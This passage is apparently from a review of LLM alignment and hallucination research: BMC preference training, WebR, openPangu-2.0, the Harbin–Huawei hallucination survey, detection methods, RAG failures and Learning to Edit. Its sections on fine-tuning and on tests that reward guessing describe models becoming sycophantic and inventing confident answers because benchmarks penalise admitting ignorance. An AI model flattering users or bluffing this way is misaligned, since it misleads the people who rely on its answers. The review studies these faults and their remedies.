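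The second phase changes the DPO loss. Ordinary DPO adds up a log-probability ratio for every token in an answer and counts all tokens equally, so a single wrong name can have little influence in a long answer. BMC finds the tokens that differ between the two answers and multiplies the contribution of each by

$$\lambda = 1 + \min\left(\frac{1}{p},\, \delta\right),$$

where *p* is the probability that the model currently gives the token and δ is a cap. All other tokens keep a weight of 1. With δ = 3, a differing token with *p* = 0.5 gets a weight of 1 + 2 = 3. At *p* = 0.1, 1/*p* is 10, so the cap applies and the weight is 1 + 3 = 4. Since *p* cannot exceed 1, every differing token counts at least double.

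For the rewritten answer, the formula puts the most weight on corrections to which the model still assigns a low probability. Jiang and colleagues noticed that the first token of a wrong passage usually has a low probability, while the tokens after it have higher ones because they follow naturally from the first. Weighting the losing answer's tokens by 1/*p* therefore concentrates the penalty on the point where the answer goes wrong.

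The team tested BMC on question answering and mathematics with Llama2-7B, and on open-ended requests with Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B. The table gives the Llama results, with average accuracies in the first two columns. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard measure how often an LLM judge prefers the model's answer to a reference answer, and the AlpacaEval figure corrects for answer length. SimPO is an alternative to DPO that needs no reference copy of the model.

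| Training | Questions | Mathematics | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 61.3 | 48.3 | 16.0 | 17.6 |
| SimPO | 59.1 | 48.9 | 21.3 | 26.6 |
| Rewritten pairs only | 63.4 | 49.1 | 20.6 | 16.8 |
| Token weights only | 62.5 | 48.8 | 17.7 | 17.9 |
| BMC (both) | 65.1 | 49.6 | 22.4 | 18.1 |

BMC beat DPO in every column, but the gains in mathematics and on Arena-Hard were small. On AlpacaEval 2, rewriting alone gave 4.6 of the 6.4 points gained, so a team using only one of the two phases should choose rewriting. SimPO did far better than BMC on Arena-Hard with Llama3, and slightly better with Mistral (18.4 against 17.6). Length may be part of the reason, because SimPO's answers on that test were over a third longer with Llama3 and judges tend to favour long answers. With the larger Qwen2.5-14B, BMC's advantage over DPO grew to 8.8 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 7.3 on Arena-Hard,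 though this comparison did not include SimPO.

Closer pairs were not always better in the experiments. Jiang and colleagues sorted one dataset's original pairs into six groups by how much the two answers differed, and ran ordinary DPO on each. The group with the most similar answers had the worst AlpacaEval score, 7.7, and a middle group had the best, 10.5. Another method created a similar losing answer by having the model continue the opening of the winning one, and it did slightly worse than ordinary DPO. A small difference between the answers seems to help when it contains the reason for the preference.

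The quality of the rewriting therefore matters, and GPT-4 did the rewriting in the main experiments. On AlpacaEval 2, the score fell from 22.4 to 19.8 when GPT-4 could not see the winning answer. It was 18.9 when GPT-4 instead made the winning answer worse. Jiang and colleagues suggest that models trained to write well are poor at imitating realistic mistakes.

Using GPT-4 also complicates the comparison with DPO, because BMC's training data contains text edited by a much stronger model. Some of the improvement could come from imitating GPT-4, and both open-ended tests use GPT-4 models as judges, which might favour text in that style. Replacing GPT-4 with the open-weight Llama3-70B gave almost the same scores (64.6 for questions, 49.4 for mathematics and 21.8 on AlpacaEval 2), so favouritism towards GPT-4's style probably doesn't explain the improvement. A stronger editor of any kind might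 still help, because Llama3-70B is also far larger than the models being trained. A fairer comparison would be with plain DPO trained on winning answers that GPT-4 had polished freely.

The method adds little expense or training time. At the prices of the time, Jiang and colleagues estimated GPT-4 charges of $44 for about 16,000 question-answering pairs, $228 for 40,000 mathematics pairs and $876 for 61,000 open-ended pairs. The token weights added less than 1% to training time, because DPO already computes the probabilities used to calculate them.

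### Web pages as instruction data

Web Reconstruction, or WebR, is a method for an earlier stage, collecting instruction data. Unlike Self-Instruct, it starts from ordinary web pages and needs no hand-written tasks. *Instruction-Tuning Data Synthesis from Scratch via Web Reconstruction* (2025) describes two routes. In "Web as Instruction", a language model invents a rewriting task for a page, such as turning a rambling article on Mars into a short guide to its moons. The model then responds to a request made up of the page and the task. In "Web as Response", the model works out what request the page might answer, then drafts and refines its own response to that request. Neither route requires the page to be tidy or to contain ready-made questions and answers. The method is also a chapter of Yuxin Jiang's doctoral thesis, *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models*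 (Jiang, 2025), which reports that WebR significantly improved the diversity and scalability of the data over existing synthetic methods.

The laboratory was probably involved in WebR, but the evidence is indirect. BMC is another chapter of the thesis, and Jiang thanks Yufei Wang and Xingshan Zeng, both Noah's Ark co-authors of the BMC paper, as collaborators. The thanks are for the doctoral work as a whole rather than for WebR specifically.

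### Reception and use at Huawei

ICLR, a leading peer-reviewed machine learning conference, accepted the mistake analysis paper for 2024 and the BMC paper for 2025. Reviewers check the methods and reasoning but do not normally rerun the experiments. All the scores above come from the teams that developed the methods, who tested them on small models that are now well behind the state of the art. The ChatGLM scores suggest that these results may not hold for current models, which usually have extensive safety training before mistake analysis is added.

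Huawei's recent models are another way to judge whether the ideas lasted. On 28 September 2026 the company released the training code for openPangu-2.0, its family of open models. The release includes one project for pre-training and SFT and another for reinforcement learning, according to TechNode's *Huawei open-sources openPangu-2.0 pretraining, SFT and RL code* (2026). The reinforcement learning code supports two algorithms, GRPO and GSPO, typically for mathematical reasoning and code generation, according to 李 (2026) in *华为盘古2.0，全栈开源*, a Chinese-language report. Both algorithms reward attempts at a problem that score above their group's average.

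The larger of the two models, openPangu-2.0-Pro, went through three stages after pre-training. According to 凤凰网科技's *余承东说到做到* (2026), these were SFT that combines fast and slow thinking, several specialised rounds of reinforcement learning, and distillation of the resulting abilities into one model. Open Source For You's *huawei open sources 505b openpangu ai drops weights and code* (2026) also describes three stages ending in distillation.

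None of these accounts mentions mistake analysis, BMC or WebR. BMC doesn't obviously fit the process they describe, since it modifies DPO, which trains on fixed preference pairs, while GRPO and GSPO do not. Mistake analysis and WebR are harder to rule out because both produce ordinary SFT examples, which the released code could process without any special feature. Only the training data would show whether Huawei used them.

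## Diagnosing and reducing hallucination: the Harbin–Huawei survey

In the Harbin–Huawei survey, Huang and colleagues classify language models' hallucinations. They trace each one to the data, the training or the way the model generates text, and look for a remedy that fits the cause.

### Naming the error

The survey divides factuality hallucinations into contradictions and fabrications. A contradiction conflicts with known facts. Crediting Thomas Edison with inventing the light bulb is one example, because he improved an existing device. A fabrication is a claim that no reliable source can confirm, such as the claim that building the Eiffel Tower wiped out the "Parisian tiger", an animal that never existed. The survey also counts overclaims as fabrications, for example calling the tower the widely recognised origin of green architecture.

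Faithfulness hallucinations take three forms. *Instruction inconsistency* means doing the wrong task. For example, a model asked to translate "What is the capital of France?" into Spanish answers "Paris". *Context inconsistency* means departing from the supplied text. For example, a passage places the source of the Nile in the Great Lakes region of central Africa, but the model's summary places it in a mountain range. *Logical inconsistency* means the model's reasoning contradicts itself.

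The survey's example of a logical inconsistency contains a mistake. In the example, a model solving 2*x* + 3 = 11 correctly reaches 2*x* = 8 but then answers *x* = 3. The survey's discussion instead gives the model's wrong answer as *x* = 4, which is the correct solution.

A false document is a harder case for the scheme. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from Meta and HKUST, gives the example of a document that places the 2024 Summer Olympics on Mars. A user asks where the Games took place according to the document. Read literally, the survey's definitions make both possible answers hallucinations, "Paris" because it is unfaithful to the document and "Mars" because it is false. Calling "Mars" a hallucination seems harsh, since the user asked what the document says. A model could avoid both faults by answering that the document places the Games on Mars but they were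 really in Paris.

Bang and colleagues argue that the survey confuses hallucination with factuality. They define an *intrinsic* hallucination as output inconsistent with the input and an *extrinsic* one as output inconsistent with the training data, and they treat whether the output is true as a separate question. The table applies both sets of definitions to five answers.

| Answer | Harbin–Huawei survey | HalluLens |
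|---|---|---|
| "Paris", when the document says Mars | Faithfulness hallucination | Intrinsic hallucination |
| "Mars", repeating the document | Factuality hallucination | Not a hallucination |
| Tokyo as the latest Summer Olympics, from a model with no data after 2023 | Factuality hallucination | Not a hallucination |
| A description of a bookshop that does not exist | Factuality hallucination | Extrinsic hallucination |
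| Edison as inventor of the light bulb, a myth in the training data | Factuality hallucination | Not a hallucination |

The distinction matters for choosing a remedy. A model that invents a bookshop should have declined to answer, whereas a model with outdated knowledge needs newer documents. But users care whether an answer is right, and they cannot inspect the training data. Bang and colleagues often cannot inspect it either, so they use Wikipedia as a stand-in for it. The survey also partly answers the objection by treating outdated knowledge as a separate cause with its own remedies.

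The terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" are older than *HalluLens*. In earlier research on text generation, an intrinsic hallucination contradicted the source document, and an extrinsic one could not be verified from it. *Siren's Song in the AI Ocean*, a rival 2023 survey by Yue Zhang and colleagues, divides hallucinations into three types: conflicts with the user's input, with the model's own earlier output, and with facts. It calls the second type "context-conflicting", but in the Harbin–Huawei survey "context" means text supplied by the user, so anyone comparing results across the two schemes needs to allow for the difference.

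### Detecting it

Fact-checking software splits an answer into separate claims and looks each one up in a trusted source. A version that needs fewer resources has the model write questions about its own draft, answer them, and look for disagreements. This can catch slips, but the model may repeat an error it learned in training. For a summary, the software can instead check whether the source document supports each sentence.

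Uncertainty estimation detects possible hallucinations without a reference source. A program checks for words to which the model gave a low probability, or runs the same question several times and compares the answers. If each answer gives a different discoverer of the moons of Mars, the model is probably hallucinating. But the method can miss errors the model has learned, such as the Edison myth, because the model may repeat them every time with high probability.

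In *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026) tested 46 measures of uncertainty on three small open models. They scored each measure by the probability that it rates a bad answer as more uncertain than a good one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Most measures were useful on short factual questions but much weaker at finding answers that departed from a supplied document. For one Llama model, the best measure on that task scored 0.69, while counting the tokens in the answer scored 0.75, because longer answers contained more hallucinations. The ranking of the measures also changed almost completely from one task to another, so a developer would need to test a measure on the intended task before relying on it.

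Another approach trains a small classifier, called a probe, to read the model's internal activations. Yao, Feng and Xia (2026), in *When Answers Stray from Questions*, found that such probes can fail on unfamiliar subjects. With the model Qwen3-14B, one existing probe scored 0.82 on biomedical questions after training on that subject, but 0.55 after training only on general questions. The researchers' solution is to remove the part of the answer's representation that points in the same direction as the question's. If *a* and *q* are the lists of numbers representing the answer and the question, the new probe reads

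$$v = a - \frac{a \cdot q}{\|q\|^2}\,q.$$

For instance, if *q* is (1, 0) and *a* is (3, 2), then *v* is (0, 2). With this change, a probe trained on general questions scored 0.77 on the biomedical ones. These two 2026 studies cover only detection, so they don't measure how well the survey's remedies work on current models.

### Matching a remedy to the cause

Some hallucinations begin in the pre-training data. A model repeats the Edison myth because many web pages do. The remedy is to *filter the data*, favouring reliable sources and removing duplicates. Only a developer who controls pre-training can do this, and it is becoming harder as the web fills with model-written text.

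Other errors arise at the *knowledge boundary*, where a fact is too rare or too recent for the model to have learned it. In one example, a model is asked what causes phenylketonuria, a rare inherited disease, and names the haemoglobin gene. The actual cause is a mutation in the PAH gene. A developer can supply the missing fact through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which gives the model documents to answer from, or through *model editing*, which usually changes the parameters that affect a particular fact. Editing avoids retraining the whole model, but Huang and colleagues warn that many successive edits can damage its other abilities.

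Fine-tuning can increase hallucination. The survey cites research by Zorik Gekhman and colleagues, who found that models learned new facts slowly during supervised fine-tuning and hallucinated more as they learned them. Instruction data is therefore a poor way to add knowledge. Preference training can lead to *sycophancy*, in which the model tells people what they want to hear because annotators rewarded agreement. Combining several people's judgments, or having a language model point out flaws that annotators missed, can improve the preference data and reduce sycophancy.

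Finally, the model may have the right information and still produce the wrong words. Random sampling sometimes selects an unlikely word, and models often pay more attention to what they have just written than to a passage supplied earlier. *Context-aware decoding* addresses the second problem by favouring words that the passage makes more likely. It weights each possible next word by

$$p_{\text{with}} \times \left(\frac{p_{\text{with}}}{p_{\text{without}}}\right)^{\alpha},$$

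where the two probabilities are those the model gives the word with and without the passage, and α sets the strength of the correction. Suppose a model summarising the Nile passage is choosing between "lakes" and "mountains". With the passage, it gives each a probability of 0.5. Without it, the probabilities are 0.2 and 0.8. If α is 1, the weights are 1.25 and 0.3125, so "lakes" now has an 80% chance.

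If a document wrongly said that the Olympics took place on Mars, the same correction would make a model more likely to repeat the claim. A remedy for unfaithful answers can therefore increase factual errors, which is a good reason to identify the type of error first.

The cause of a hallucination may not be clear from the output alone. A useful test is to give the model a short, reliable passage containing the answer. If it now answers correctly, it probably lacked the knowledge or could not recall it. If it still gets the answer wrong, more documents are unlikely to help.

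### How retrieval fails

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is the most flexible remedy for missing knowledge, because a developer can update the documents without changing the model. A system can search once before answering, repeatedly as it works through a problem, or after drafting an answer to check it. Huang and colleagues devote a section to how these systems still hallucinate.

The search itself may go wrong. In one example, a user asks for the boiling point of water at sea level, which the model could probably answer without searching. The system searches anyway, finds a passage about high altitudes, and answers 95°C. In another, a user asks about the fastest mile on a track, and the system finds a car's speed record. A third user asks which university the discoverer of penicillin attended. The system finds a page on Alexander Fleming's work that does not mention his education,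 and the model invents a degree from Oxford. Possible solutions are to search only when necessary, rewrite ambiguous questions, and split complex ones into steps.

Problems can also come from the document collection, which may contain errors. Some search models favour text written by language models over text written by people. Systems usually cut long documents into chunks, often of about 100 words, and a cut in the wrong place can separate a claim from the sentence that explains it.

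Even when the search succeeds, the model may use the result badly. Irrelevant passages can distract it, and it tends to overlook information in the middle of a long input. The passage may also conflict with what the model learned in training. Early studies found that smaller models often answered from their training instead of the passage. Later work found larger models very receptive to outside evidence, so false passages can lead them to wrong answers. To find the fault in a particular system, a developer can start by checking whether the retrieved passages contain the answer. If they don't, the search needs work. If they do, the problem is how the model used them.

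### Learning to Edit

Noah's Ark Lab is more directly connected to a related remedy, *Learning to Edit* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which trains a model to apply updated facts that appear in its prompt. Ten of its twelve authors worked at the laboratory, and the first author was again the intern Yuxin Jiang.

In the first phase, the researchers fine-tune the model on 60,000 examples, each pairing an update with a question whose answer the update should or should not change. If the update changes the city where football originated, for example, the model should give a new answer about the origin of soccer but the same answer about the sport's governing body. Half the examples contain only the relevant update, and the rest add one or two similar ones so that the model learns to handle imperfect search results.

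The second phase takes place when the model is in use. A search program stores all the updates, finds the three that most closely match the user's question, and adds them to the question. A new update requires no further training.

Jiang and colleagues compared the method with several others on Llama2-Chat-7B. *Portability* measures whether the model can use a new fact in a related question, and *locality* measures whether unrelated answers stay the same. SERAC passes affected questions to a second model, while MEND and ROME change the original model's parameters.

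| Method | Edit success | Portability | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning to Edit | 99.9 | 86.7 | 80.6 |
| Same prompt, no training | 75.0 | 54.2 | 48.2 |
| SERAC | 99.5 | 65.4 | 74.8 |
| MEND | 86.5 | 56.0 | 87.3 |
| ROME | 90.0 | 42.8 | 51.4 |

The large gain in portability is the main result. In one test, the researchers changed the award won by the actor Harrison Ford to the I. I. Rabi Prize, then asked about the award won by Melissa Mathison's husband. The trained model correctly identified the husband as Ford and gave the new answer, while five other methods failed. The second row of the table suggests that the gain came from the training, because the same prompt did much worse without it.

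These scores come from tests in which the model received the correct update directly. When the update had to be found in a store, portability fell from 86.2 after 10 edits to 76.6 after 1,000. Average performance on general tests hardly changed, but scores on two tests of common sense fell by about three points. The method does not replace the old fact inside the model. If the search misses the update, the model is likely to give its old answer, so the method has much the same weaknesses as RAG.

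*Reason-KE++* (Wu, Ding and colleagues, 2025) later found that a model fine-tuned to use updates could still fall back on what it already knew. For instance, it answered "Houston" to a question involving NASA even though an update had changed the answer. Rewarding correct intermediate steps raised the model's average accuracy on multi-step questions from 90.2% to 95.5%. Rewarding only the final answer improved accuracy but badly damaged the reasoning. The main comparisons did not include Learning to Edit, so they do not show whether it has the same fault.

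### Tests that reward guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech give a different explanation in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). They show mathematically that pre-training produces errors even when every training document is true. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model that has not learned a person's birthday cannot work it out. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, the theory predicts that the pre-trained model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

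Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but popular benchmarks discourage this. Nine of the ten that the researchers examined give no credit for "I don't know". A guess might score a point, so a model that always guesses will outscore an equally knowledgeable one that declines when unsure.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in each question and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. At a threshold of 90%, a mistake costs nine points. A model that is 80% sure can then expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 point from answering, so it should decline. At 95%, it can expect 0.5 points and should answer. (The paper gives a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 75%, but its own formula gives 3.)

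The Harbin–Huawei survey anticipates part of this argument. It observes that ordinary SFT makes a model complete every response without letting it express uncertainty, so the model can learn to invent answers to questions beyond its knowledge instead of declining them. Kalai and colleagues add that developers may leave this problem in place because a more cautious model would fall in the rankings. The survey describes many benchmarks that score by accuracy but does not raise this concern. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) extends the point to preference training, where annotators who favor confident answers can have a similar effect.

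The proposal is based on an argument about incentives and has not yet been shown to reduce hallucination. It also requires models to judge their own confidence, and the weak results for many uncertainty measures suggest this may be difficult, at least for small models.

According to a more pessimistic theory, no language model can avoid hallucination on every possible input. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) attributes the proof to Xu and colleagues and concludes that, if it is correct, developers should aim to manage hallucinations and disclose the risk. Kalai and colleagues reply that a system could answer a fixed set of questions from a database and decline all others. The disagreement depends largely on whether declining counts as an error. In the proof, hallucination means any departure from the correct answer, which would seem to include "I don't know", but most users would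 not call that a hallucination.

### Reception and later use

Huang and colleagues revised the survey considerably between the 2023 preprint and the version in *ACM Transactions on Information Systems*. They added overclaims as a form of fabrication, a discussion of flawed instruction data, and the section on RAG failures, but they did not correct the equation mistake. The final text must be later than the "January 2024" in its header, because it mentions Joe Biden's withdrawal from the US presidential race in July 2024. Yao and colleagues cite it as a 2025 publication.

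Bang and colleagues reject the survey's definitions but still call it one of two frequently cited surveys on hallucination. In *HAD*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) expanded its categories to eleven and trained models to identify, locate and correct each type of error. GPT-4o produced most of the roughly 90,000 training examples by inserting a mistake into a correct answer.

On the researchers' own test, their 14-billion-parameter model correctly judged whether an answer contained a hallucination 89.1% of the time, compared with 63.1% for GPT-4o. That test used the same kind of artificial mistakes as the training data, which gave their model an advantage. On a separate set of real model responses to general requests, their model scored 79.9% and GPT-4o scored 81.3%.

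The model was weakest on factual contradictions, which it often judged to be correct. Xu and colleagues then gave it relevant text from Wikipedia. Its scores, on a scale of 0 to 100 that penalises both missed errors and false alarms, rose from 81.5 to 98.0 for invented people, objects and concepts, and from 26.9 to 52.2 for muddled or misinterpreted facts. For simple misremembered facts, such as the claim that Galileo discovered the moons of Mars, the score rose only from 35.9 to 37.8.
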